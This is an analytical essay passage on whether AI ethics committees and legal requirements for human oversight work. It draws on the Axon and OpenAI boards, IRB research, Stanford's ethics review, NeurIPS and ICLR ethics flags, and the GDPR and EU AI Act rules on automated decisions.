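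Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, took its board more seriously, at least for a while. The twelve members included academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine of them credited the board with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and persuading the company to withdraw a tool for collecting social media data. They had joined knowing that they were "advisory only", and Axon had rejected their advice before.

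In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against a small pilot of a drone armed with a Taser, which police would have used only when it might let them avoid firing a gun. Weeks later, after a gunman killed children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools and other public places. In the Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*, former members point out that the board had never evaluated that use. Nine members resigned on 6 June, and Axon halted the project.

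The resignations halted the project, which the vote had not done, but only temporarily. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) found that Axon was still exploring the idea a year later and had bought a drone manufacturer, although it had not shipped an armed drone to any customer. The old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website, which is a good reason for a board to publish somewhere the company doesn't control. A company executive led the new advisory council, which had published no reports on the site.

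The board's success on facial recognition was also temporary. In December 2025 Axon was testing the technology on police body cameras in Edmonton, Canada, according to the Daily Excelsior's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. Axon's chief executive called this early research rather than a product launch. The board's former chair, Barry Friedman, objected that there had been too little public debate and expert vetting. Still, the board delayed the technology by about six years, although it could only advise.

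OpenAI's committee has much stronger powers. A nonprofit controls OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and the committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object to OpenAI's 2025 restructuring on certain conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists conditions that let the committee require safety measures and even halt a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit. The committee's chair can't sit on the board of the business but can attend its meetings. On safety and security, the directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.

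In a signed agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI promised its committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security in developing and releasing models. The agreement leaves the details to a separate contract, so it doesn't settle whether every release needs the committee's consent or can go ahead unless the committee objects. OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about material changes to the committee's authority, and either side can take a dispute to court. Google's council had no such protection. But advance notice of a change is weaker than the power to veto it, and the committee's authority covers safety and security, so a model that treats job applicants unfairly might fall outside it.

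The committee is also less separate from the company than its chair's position suggests. Only the chair and one other director of the nonprofit must stay off the business's board, and that other director need not sit on the committee. A critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. That criticism concerns the nonprofit as a whole, and a committee could delay a release without outsiders knowing.

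Neither attorney general's document mentions a release that the committee has stopped, so it's unclear whether the committee has ever used its power to stop one. The California agreement requires annual public reports on progress towards OpenAI's mission, but doesn't require the committee to publish its decisions. Publishing them would be an easy improvement. Even a yearly count of the releases the committee had delayed or changed would help outsiders judge whether its power is more than formal.

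Ethics committees at public bodies can have the same weakness as Axon's board. West Midlands Police, in England, and the region's elected police commissioner set up a committee in 2019 to advise on the force's data projects, but the chief constable makes the decisions. Committee members had raised concerns about one project, a model for predicting who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife. In 2020 the developers found a coding error that made the model far less accurate than they had believed, and work stopped before officers used it. The error would probably have ended the project even without the committee. The committee's most useful contribution may have been publishing its papers, which let outsiders learn about the failure.

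### Insiders and outsiders

Internal committees have reported more outright refusals than these outside boards. In interviews for *Money, Mimicry and Mind Control* (2021), a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal, the heads of AI ethics at Google, Microsoft and IBM described products that panels of executives and other leaders had curbed. Google had blocked new features for analysing emotions, Microsoft had restricted software that mimics voices, and IBM had turned down a client who wanted an advanced facial-recognition system. Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021) reported that Google's cloud division had also declined, after weeks of internal discussion, to help a financial firm decide whom to lend to.

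Executives on the committee can say no to a proposal because they already run the company. They can see it before anyone has signed a contract, when dropping it is cheap, and ask the engineers how it works. Outsiders may not hear about a product until the company has spent millions on it.

These examples come from the companies themselves, though, and we don't know how many risky projects the same panels approved. Facial recognition and emotion analysis were also controversial enough that refusing them may have been good business. It is less clear whether a panel would stop a profitable product whose harms the public would probably never notice, since an executive on the panel whose bonus depends on sales has little reason to do so.

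Being close to the research can also improve supervision. GAO interviewed 11 organisations that run review boards. Four of the five based inside institutions routinely visited research sites, compared with two of the six independent ones. But none of those four made routine visits when reviewing studies for other institutions. They seem to have supervised well partly because the research was nearby.

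The argument for appointing outsiders is that they can disagree with the company at less risk to themselves. Axon's nine members resigned together and published their reasons without losing their main jobs, which few employees could do. They also valued the access their seats gave them, because it let them warn lawmakers and the public about products that police suppliers were only considering. A board can carry out a threat to resign only once, because its members give up that access when they leave, as Axon's did.

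Ryan Calo, a law professor who was one of the nine, told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop" because ethics isn't legally binding. A law could combine the two kinds of committee. An internal panel would review ideas early, and an outside body with access to the same test results would have to approve the riskiest products before release. The outside body would need its own budget and a duty to publish its refusals, or it could become as dependent on the company as the internal panel.

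## Whether committee review changes what gets built

A committee that can refuse projects may never do so, or may refuse the wrong ones. It can also influence a project without refusing it, by asking for a safer design. Medical research is the best place to start looking for these effects because its committees have been reviewing studies for more than half a century.

### What studies of medical boards have measured

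In 2011 Abbott and Grady reviewed 43 studies of American ethics review boards. The studies showed that boards differed in how they applied the rules and how long they took, but did not show how well the boards protected people. In *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (2015), Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues searched more widely and found 198 studies published up to March 2014, mostly from North America and Europe.

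About three-quarters of the studies of ethics review that Nicholls and colleagues examined looked at administrative matters, such as how often a committee met or how long it took to decide. Only seven studied the people who took part in research. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of committees' decisions, but none defined these terms precisely enough to measure them. Nicholls and colleagues found no controlled trials of ethics review, randomised or otherwise.

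Few studies have followed projects over time, and even those provide little evidence about safety. One found that, of the projects a British committee approved between 1970 and 1978, researchers had completed 43% and abandoned 20%. Without similar unreviewed projects for comparison, we can't tell whether the committee made any of the approved projects safer.

*Some reflections on evaluating institutional review board effectiveness* (2015) argues that more research on boards' staffing, speed or consistency won't fill this gap unless it also measures study participants' welfare and rights. It calls for randomised trials or research that follows groups of studies from the start. In October 2024, an FDA official told a public webinar that there were still no validated measures of how well boards protect people.

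The webinar was part of the government's response to GAO, which had found that the two responsible agencies had never assessed how effective IRBs are. Its summary, *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024), describes four approaches: checking whether approved studies follow the rules, accrediting the boards, judging the quality of their discussions, and asking research participants about their experience. GAO has since closed its recommendation as implemented because the agencies consulted experts, although the health department adopted no new way of measuring effectiveness.

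Of the four approaches, only asking about participants' experience comes close to measuring outcomes. Luke Gelinas, a senior board chair at Advarra, warned in the webinar against relying on it, because people may suffer harm that even an excellent board could not have foreseen, and a careless board may be lucky and see no harm. This is a good reason not to judge a board by one study, but it is a much weaker objection to a trial that randomly assigns thousands of studies to different kinds of review, since luck should largely even out.

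Simple comparisons over time have a different problem. Coleman and Bouësseau (2008), in *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?*, point out that injuries might rise after a country introduces committees because researchers have moved to more serious diseases, where greater risks are justified. They also suggest asking whether researchers follow the committee's instructions, which is much easier to answer. An inspector could compare the approved plan with what happened in the clinic.

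We know more about what review panels ask researchers to change. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 reviews by 20 panels at large American medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of reviews, and often asked for changes to the research design. Yet in half the reviews, the panel did not compare the study's risks with its benefits, and in 21% of reviews of studies with more than minimal risk, it did not address ways to reduce that risk.

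Medical boards do change studies, most reliably by rewriting the consent form. A clearer form may help someone avoid a study they would not want to join, but it does not make the study less dangerous for those who do join.

### Committees that read the same plan

If committees reliably identified dangerous features, they should object to roughly the same things in the same plan. England's Health Research Authority, which coordinates 67 committees, tests this by sending one real application to many of them. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analysed two of these exercises and a third that a research team ran without telling the committees.

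| Plan | Committees | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections | 15 | 9 asked for changes or answers, 6 refused |
| Boxes meant to make it safer for babies to sleep beside their parents | 20 | 15 asked for changes or answers, 5 refused |
| Feeding of premature babies around blood transfusions | 12 | 9 approved in the end, 3 refused |

The herbal medicine trial would have failed at six committees and had a good chance of passing at the other nine. The minutes did not make clear why some committees refused it while others asked for changes. The 15 committees raised 130 different themes, but more than half of the committees agreed on only eight of these.

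To measure this, Trace and Kolstoe calculated the share of each committee's themes that most other committees also raised. The average was 0.23 for the herbal medicine plan, 0.35 for the sleep boxes and 0.32 for the feeding trial. A committee that spots a danger the others missed also lowers its own score, so a low score is not always a bad sign. But many of the less common points about the herbal medicine plan concerned the wording of information sheets and other paperwork.

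In the first two exercises, the committees could not question the researchers, which probably made the committees look less consistent than they normally are. In the feeding trial, the researchers attended six of the meetings and were available by phone for the others. The disagreement there was also easier to understand, because all three committees that refused objected to enrolling babies by default, with parents able to opt out. Two of the three seemed to reject this for any randomised trial.

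People can reasonably disagree about opt-out consent, and legislators could settle the matter with a rule if they wanted every committee to decide it the same way. Six refusals without clear reasons are harder to defend. A researcher who gets one of them does not know what to fix, and may try to have the next plan reviewed elsewhere.

### Stanford's condition for grant money

Ethics review of AI research is much newer, but in some cases we know more about how researchers responded. Stanford University started its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to cover the wider risks to society that American review boards leave out. The panel has influence because Stanford's AI institute does not release a grant until the applicants have completed the review.

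Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues designed the process and describe it in *ESR* (2021). Applicants write at least a page on how their project could harm society, particular groups or other countries, and explain how their design will reduce these risks. The institute chooses which proposals it wants to fund based on merit and sends only those to the panel. At least two panel members, one from a related field and one from a different field, read each proposal and rate their concern from 1 to 5.

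The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. All applicants get written comments, but only some have to reply. The exchange continues until the panel is satisfied or recommends against funding, and the institute makes the final decision. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* reports that the exchange takes one to two weeks.

In the first year the panel reviewed six large proposals and 35 for small "seed" grants. It asked for replies on all six large ones and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41.

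Researchers on one of the large projects planned AI tutors for schools. The panel worried that a tutor rewarded for keeping students engaged would focus on those least likely to drop out, and that schools might use it to replace teachers. The researchers agreed to three steps that someone could check later: designing the system for use with a teacher in the room, testing it with diverse groups of students, and consulting experts on educational equity.

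The panel got less from a project on sensors that detect stress at work. The panel asked which design features would protect workers from oppressive employers. The researchers explained how they would protect the data, but not what should happen once a company sold the technology. The panel then accepted their promise to describe the sensors' privacy features, and why these matter, in every paper from the project, though an employer who wants to monitor staff can easily ignore those descriptions.

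After the first round, Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 small projects, and 23 responded. Of these, 58% felt that the review had influenced their project's design, though with so few responses the 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 77%. All respondents were willing to go through the review again, but 37% of those who had not had to reply to the panel would repeat it only if required.

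The interviews were more informative because the interviewers could ask what had changed. They spoke to 16 researchers from 15 projects. Four named a concrete change, and one of them had rebuilt the project's main research question around privacy. Six others were at an early stage and expected the review to shape their work later. Five did not think the review had changed their design, and another had already collected the data that worried the panel.

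Self-reports like these can show that a review reached researchers while they could still change their plans, and they can help an investigator decide what to look for. They can't establish that the researchers made the change, that they wouldn't have made it anyway, or that it prevented any harm. Researchers also have reason to speak well of a process they must pass to get funding. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of attitudes before the review, and that a few people applied to the programme partly because it included the review.

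By November 2024 the panel had reviewed over 160 proposals, involving more than 250 researchers and $67 million in funding, according to a submission by the AI institute Stanford HAI (2024) to the US National Science Foundation. The most common risks were bias, found in 80% of the institute's projects, and deliberate misuse, found in 61%. Researchers on one project, a tool to predict how toxic new chemicals would be, realised that someone could use it to invent poisons. They promised to monitor its use, and the panel pushed for stronger measures. The researchers then consulted policymakers and other scientists, and voluntarily returned to the panel for more advice.

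With this many proposals, Stanford could learn more than it did from the survey. The panel uses its ratings to decide who must reply, so an outside team could compare projects just above the cut-off with those just below it, which should be similar in risk. If the projects that required a reply had better safeguards two years later, the exchange with the panel was probably the reason. Stanford also planned to revisit the researchers' commitments in their annual grant reports, which would be a simple way to count how many they kept.

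### Papers flagged at NeurIPS

The Stanford panel reviews projects before they start, whereas NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, reviews papers when most of the work is done. In 2021, the ordinary reviewers could flag a paper for a separate ethics review, usually by two people with relevant expertise. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that the organisers meant these reviews to educate authors rather than police them.

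The reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 papers. The conference conditionally accepted eight papers, requiring changes for ethical reasons, and eventually accepted all eight. It rejected one on ethical grounds because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes in time. A separate track for datasets, which joined the process late, rejected another paper partly for ethical reasons.

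The eight conditional acceptances are the best evidence that the process changed anything, because the organisers could withhold publication until they were satisfied. These acceptances were only 3% of the flagged papers. Other authors made improvements voluntarily, but authors replied to only 31% of the ethics reviews.

Flagged papers also had a lower acceptance rate, 16% compared with 25.6% for all submissions. Ethics review does not explain the whole difference, because some reviewers flagged papers they disliked for other reasons, such as poorly presented results, and those papers would have done badly anyway.

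The organisers also had an unusually good way to test whether reviewers flagged the right papers, because they had given 882 submissions to two independent sets of reviewers for a broader experiment on consistency.

| | Second set flagged the paper | Second set did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set flagged the paper | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| First set did not | 19 | 840 | 859 |
| Total | 22 | 860 | 882 |

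The two sets of reviewers agreed on 843 papers (3 + 840), or 95.6%. Because they left nearly all papers unflagged, they would have agreed on most of them even if they had flagged the same number at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely.

The first set flagged 2.61% of the papers and the second 2.49%. If they had chosen at random, the probability of both flagging a given paper would have been 0.0261 × 0.0249, or about 0.0006. The probability of neither flagging it would have been 0.9739 × 0.9751, or about 0.9496. Together these give an expected agreement of about 0.9503 (using unrounded figures). Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

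(0.9558 − 0.9503) ÷ (1 − 0.9503) ≈ 0.11

Whether a paper got an ethics review depended mostly on who read it. When one set of reviewers flagged a paper, the other set also flagged it only about 13% of the time. Both sets flagged the same three papers, while chance alone would have produced an overlap of about half a paper.

This kappa concerns only which papers went to ethics review. Agreement among the ethics reviewers themselves seems to have been considerably better. Among papers with two ethics reviews, both reviewers saw an ethical issue in about 39%, neither did in about 35%, and they disagreed about the remaining 26%. A similar calculation gives a kappa of roughly 0.5, although the reviewers may have influenced each other because they joined the same discussion. They also disagreed in about 35% of cases about whether the authors had adequately acknowledged the issue.

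The selection of papers was therefore the weaker part of the process, but it can be improved with little effort. Late in the process, the organisers searched all submissions for the names of datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons, and found papers that reviewers had failed to flag. A search like this can't determine whether a study is ethical, but it applies the same check to every paper.

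In later years reviewers flagged more papers, though the share has changed little. These are the figures for the main track.

| Year | Submissions | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% |
| 2022 | 10,411 | 362 | 3.5% |
| 2023 | 12,345 | 395 | 3.2% |

*Reflections on the NeurIPS 2023 Ethics Review Process* (NeurIPS, 2023) reports that 474 papers were flagged for ethics review in 2022 and 502 in 2023, including the datasets track. Flags have risen much faster at ICLR, another leading AI conference, from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026.

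### What authors did after a flag

The ICLR figures come from *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026), which examined papers for changes instead of asking authors whether they had made any. ICLR publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. Between 2022 and 2026, reviewers flagged 2,498 papers, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. Nishi and colleagues found later versions of 446 of these 1,857 papers and compared each with the original.

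In 217 cases the authors made no visible change related to the ethical concern. In another 153 they mainly changed the text, for instance by adding a paragraph on possible harms. Only 76 papers, or 17%, showed a change in the research itself or in how the authors handled it, such as removing details that could identify people, obtaining consent or restricting access to their data.

Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions when preparing the rejected paper for another venue. This would fit with many of them seeing the ethical concern as an obstacle to publication. One author told Nishi and colleagues that peer review was "really about an editorial process". But only three of the 25 authors invited for interviews agreed, so the interviews are weak evidence about authors in general.

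The 17% figure is a poor estimate of the effect of ethics flags, and could be too high or too low. Some of the 76 teams might have made the same changes without a flag, and there is no group of unflagged papers to compare them with. But many flags may have been mistaken, as they were at NeurIPS, in which case researchers were right to leave their work unchanged. The figure also excludes the 641 flagged papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors had the most reason to satisfy reviewers, and any projects that researchers abandoned because of a flag.

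Still, the contrast with Stanford makes sense, because by the time someone submits a paper, they have usually collected the data and run the experiments, and changing the method could mean months of extra work. A Stanford applicant can change a plan by rewriting a page. Nishi and colleagues recommend an ethics review before the full paper, and want authors to disclose earlier flags when they resubmit. Disclosure would be particularly useful because two sets of reviewers rarely flag the same paper.

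### Whether committees understand AI projects

A committee can ask for a useful change only if it can find the problem. Haule, Mloka and Aboud (2026), in *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*, interviewed 25 members and staff of ten health research ethics committees in Tanzania. The 15 members included five doctors, three lawyers and one information technologist.

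Most members and half the staff had more than five years' experience, but the interviewees said this had not prepared them for AI. They found it hard to judge whether an algorithm was valid, and their written procedures did not mention AI. One head of staff could check that the forms were complete but said assessing fairness or bias was "beyond our current capacity". Another said it was nearly impossible to monitor AI studies after approval.

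Many committees relied on outside experts. Such experts are useful, but applications pile up when they are unavailable. If committee members can't follow an expert's reasoning, the expert in effect makes the decision, despite having no vote under rules like China's.

These interviews took place in 2023 and 2024 in Tanzania, where many committees lack money and staff, so the findings may not apply to a well-funded committee in Beijing or Boston in late 2026. However, Liu Junrong has raised the same concern about committees in China. Even NeurIPS, which could recruit from the whole AI field in 2021, had 92 ethics reviewers with expertise in discrimination and fairness but only 13 who could advise on legal compliance. Reviewers flagged 34 papers for discrimination and fairness problems and 28 for legal compliance problems.

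Interviews also measure how confident people feel, which can differ from how well they perform. A better test would be to send committees a realistic AI plan with, say, ten deliberate flaws, such as test data that overlap with the training data, and count how many each committee finds. GAO listed mock research plans among the ways to measure boards' effectiveness, and its undercover test of three boards was a small example. Such a trial could also show whether adding one machine learning expert to a committee makes much difference.

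### Projects that nobody submits

Supporters of review can reply that these studies all miss its main benefit, which is deterring researchers from submitting bad plans or getting them to fix those plans first. The panel at Stanford supported every proposal in its first year, which would happen if deterrence worked perfectly, but also if the panel approved everything regardless of the danger.

Committee review plausibly has some effect on what gets built. Coleman and Bouësseau argue that in a country with no review, requiring approval "should help weed out the truly egregious cases" of misconduct. The requirement also makes researchers write down a plan, and preparing for review can improve a proposal before the panel reads it. An engineer at Stanford described spending two hours with colleagues thinking up harmful uses of their technology because they didn't want to embarrass themselves in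 front of the panel.

The NeurIPS organisers reported that the share of flagged papers in the datasets track fell from 25% to 11% in the year to 2023, which they took as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. They may be right, but submissions to that track had more than doubled, and the newcomers may have worked on less sensitive data. In the main track, flags for discrimination and fairness rose from 47 to 122 over the same period. This doesn't prove that papers got worse, because reviewers now had to name at least one area of concern, which many had not done the year before.

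Deterrence also depends on how likely people are to get caught and what happens if they are. At NeurIPS in 2021, a questionable paper had a good chance of escaping notice, and the conference rejected only one main-track paper on ethical grounds. An author who knew this would have had little to fear. Mandatory committees like China's should deter more, since review doesn't depend on someone raising a flag, although a company can still play down the risks in its own assessment.

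A funder could test the idea with an experiment. Suppose it invites 600 researchers to apply for grants and tells a randomly chosen half that an ethics panel will review their proposals. Independent experts then rate all the proposals without knowing who received the warning, and the panel reviews every one of them before any money goes out. The results might look like this:

| Group | Dangerous proposals | Acceptable proposals | Total |
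|---|---|---|---|
| Not warned | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Warned | 15 | 155 | 170 |

In this invented case, the warning halved the number of dangerous proposals, which would be strong evidence of deterrence. It also reduced the number of acceptable ones by 15, perhaps because researchers didn't want the extra work. The funder would need to find out what happened to the missing projects. If a company funded the dangerous ones without ethics review, the warning would have done more to protect the funder's reputation than to protect the public.

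Existing records could provide weaker evidence at lower cost. Evaluators could compare universities that introduce a review in different years, as long as someone records which projects researchers were considering beforehand. They could also follow up on flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn. Nishi and colleagues found no later version of 1,411 of these, and an anonymous survey of their authors could show whether they gave up on the work, and why. The survey would also have to include authors whose rejected papers were not flagged, because many papers are abandoned after rejection for reasons unrelated to ethics.

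### Delay and cost

Reviews take time, and delaying a good project can cause harm. The burden depends heavily on how a country or institution organises review. Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, found that review was likely to be burdensome when several local boards had to approve the same study. They also noted that nobody in the United States systematically gathered national evidence on how review affects research.

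Review also takes many working hours. An English committee has up to 18 members and considers about six studies in a four-hour meeting. At full attendance, that is 12 hours of members' time per study, not counting reading time. NeurIPS needed 105 ethics reviewers in 2021, and 396 volunteered in 2023. Stanford's process is lighter for applicants. None of those interviewed wanted a shorter statement, although nearly all said they would not have time for a more demanding process.

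Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how many serious flaws the committee finds. Suppose the hospital's ranking software would prevent one death a month if it works, but has a one-in-ten chance of containing a flaw that would cause 30 deaths before anyone noticed. A two-month review would cause an expected 1.8 deaths (0.9 × 2) by delaying software that works. A committee that found every such flaw would prevent an expected three deaths (0.1 × 30), so it has to find more than 60% of them to prevent more deaths than it causes. A two-week review would cause about 0.45 expected deaths, so the committee would have to find more than 15% of the flaws.

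## What the law counts as human involvement

The law may also require human oversight once a system is in use, whatever an ethics committee decided beforehand, and legislators have given the human several different jobs. Suppose a bank's software scores a woman's loan application and recommends a refusal. A law could forbid the bank to refuse her until an employee has considered her case. It could instead require the software's maker to design it so that an employee can understand the score and overrule it. Or it could let the software refuse her immediately, as long as an employee reviews her case if she objects.

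The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires a human to be involved in making significant decisions about people, with some exceptions. The EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The UK now relies mainly on letting people appeal automated decisions to a human, as will Colorado from January 2027.

### A condition for taking the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The law firm TLT lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it. A company that relies on contract or consent must still let the person give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

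*Humans in the Lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, explains that human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated. If it is, the organisation has to offer human review as one of its safeguards.

The word "solely" creates a loophole. Suppose the bank shows an employee 960 recommended refusals in an eight-hour day, which leaves 30 seconds for each, and the employee confirms them all. If a click counted as human involvement, Article 22 would not apply, and the woman would lose the protection of the ban. She would also lose the right to have a person review the refusal, which she would have had if the bank had openly automated it under the contract exception.

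In 2019 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), summarising its own guidance and that of its European counterparts, said that human reviewers must weigh up the system's recommendation, consider all the input data along with other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2019), the ICO also warned that if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated.

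Routine agreement with the software is, by itself, weak evidence that a reviewer isn't checking its decisions. If the software is right 97% of the time, an excellent reviewer will agree with it about 97% of the time, which is close to the 100% rate of an employee who approves everything without opening a file. The more useful part of the ICO's test is whether the bank can show what the reviewer examined. But the bank may not have kept the necessary records, and a reviewer who opens every file for 30 seconds can still produce a convincing log.

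### The SCHUFA ruling

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision.

The Court disagreed. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (as quoted by Michalsons, a law firm). The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The Court relied on this finding to treat the score as a decision, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law.

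The Court also worried about a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind it. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed the woman that explanation, and the bank could hardly have explained the formula because it didn't have it.

The ruling makes a token reviewer less useful as a way to avoid Article 22. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the involvement of people at the bank did not matter because they followed the score in almost all cases. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an individual does not have to invoke it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains.

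But the ruling leaves the boundary unclear. Suppose 1,000 people with poor scores apply for loans. A bank that refuses 980 of them presumably draws strongly on the score. One that refuses 600 after looking at payslips and savings may not, and the Court gave no percentage for the cases in between. Whether the credit agency is breaking the law also depends on how its customers use the score. The agency can ask them to consider other evidence but can't observe whether they do.

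The Court also did not decide how thorough a bank employee's review must be. It left the Wiesbaden court to determine whether an exemption in German law permits this kind of scoring.

### Uber's automatic suspensions

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for making automated decisions about drivers without any human involvement, and also for telling drivers too little about these decisions. Sterling (2026), in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, described it as the second-largest fine yet under the GDPR.

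Uber's systems had temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings and, according to the authority, permanently blocked some whose ratings stayed low. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the board of European data protection regulators, says the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, explains that the deactivations counted as automated because of "the complete absence of human intervention". The deactivations had a significant effect because blocked drivers could not earn money through the app.

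This makes the case a poor test of token review, because the authority found no reviewer to assess. Uber disputes the facts and has appealed against the fine, and there was no final judgment as of October 2026. In a Reuters report on the Euronext website, the company said it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. If the courts accept that people took part, they will have to ask what those people did. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal faced that question in 2023, in an earlier case about Uber drivers, and concluded that the employees' role was little more than symbolic.

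The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed the deactivation decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Reviewing decisions first protects honest drivers, but it also lets a dishonest driver keep overcharging passengers until someone reads the file. A company could shorten this delay by having reviewers on duty at all hours. Uber can afford that, but a small competitor might not be able to.

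### Whether the EU has changed Article 22

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to rewrite Article 22, but the article appears to be unchanged as of early December 2026. The rewrite would have replaced the prohibition with a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. It would also have let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even when a human could make the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected to moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

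Both versions permit automation only in listed cases, but the looser contract exception would matter a great deal. At present, the bank must explain why it needs automation, and saving money on staff may not be a good enough reason.

In February, EU governments discussed a compromise, set out in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). The draft appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Rijo's October explainer, *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), still gives Article 22 as the EU rule. The Commission's separate changes to the AI Act moved much faster because legislators wanted to postpone August 2026 deadlines.

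### What Article 14 requires of the system

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, which develops the system or has it developed, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The article lists five things that the overseers must be able to do (European Commission, *Article 14*).

| What the overseer must be able to do | What this might mean for the bank's loan software |
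|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Loan officers know the score is unreliable for people with short credit histories, and can see if refusals suddenly double |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Training and screen design discourage officers from accepting scores by default |
| Interpret the output correctly | An officer knows whether "62" is a chance of repayment or a rank among applicants |
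| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | An officer can approve the woman's loan despite her score |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | A manager can switch off the scoring, and pending applications wait for an officer |

The provider can build these measures into the software or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to carry out. Chinese ethics committees must also consider whether users can intervene, but Article 14 applies to every high-risk system, whether or not a committee reviews it or a person signs each decision. A bank therefore can't avoid it by adding a token reviewer.

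The reference to a safe state is especially useful for physical systems. At the solvent plant in the Chinese example, a stop button that froze every valve in place could cause an accident, so a provider that takes the requirement seriously has to work out what should happen after someone presses the button.

The requirement on automation bias is easier to meet formally. A provider could add an on-screen warning and claim that officers are now aware of the bias, but people who know about a bias can still have it. Article 14 also qualifies all five abilities with "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives a provider of cheap software some room to do less.

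Oversight under Article 14 is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but a bank could give its officers all five abilities it lists and never find out whether their overrides help applicants.

### Two people for a biometric match

Remote biometric identification systems identify people by comparing, for example, a face on camera with a database. A deployer of such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

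The word "separately" matters because a second checker catches fewer errors when both checkers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a system produces 1,000 false matches, and each checker wrongly confirms 100 of them. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm about ten of the same matches (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if 50 of the false matches look so much like the wanted person that they fool everyone, and each checker makes the other 50 mistakes at random among the remaining 950, both will confirm about 53 (50 + 50 × 50 ÷ 950). A second checker who can see the first one's answer may catch even fewer errors.

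Two checkers should still catch more false matches than one, so this is probably the most concrete safeguard in Article 14. Unfortunately, it does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement would be disproportionate under EU or national law. These are the uses in which a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

### What the deployer has to do

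Good controls don't help if the bank assigns oversight to someone who can't use them, so Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

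Article 26(11) requires many deployers to tell people that a high-risk system is making or helping to make decisions about them. This should help the woman find out why the bank refused her and decide whether to challenge the refusal.

None of this requires a person to approve each decision. The bank could let the software refuse applicants by itself while an officer watches the overall figures and can stop it, an arrangement known as "human on the loop". That might satisfy the AI Act, but the bank would still break Article 22 of the GDPR unless an exception applied. Conversely, an officer might consider each refusal carefully enough to satisfy the GDPR while using software too opaque for the AI Act.

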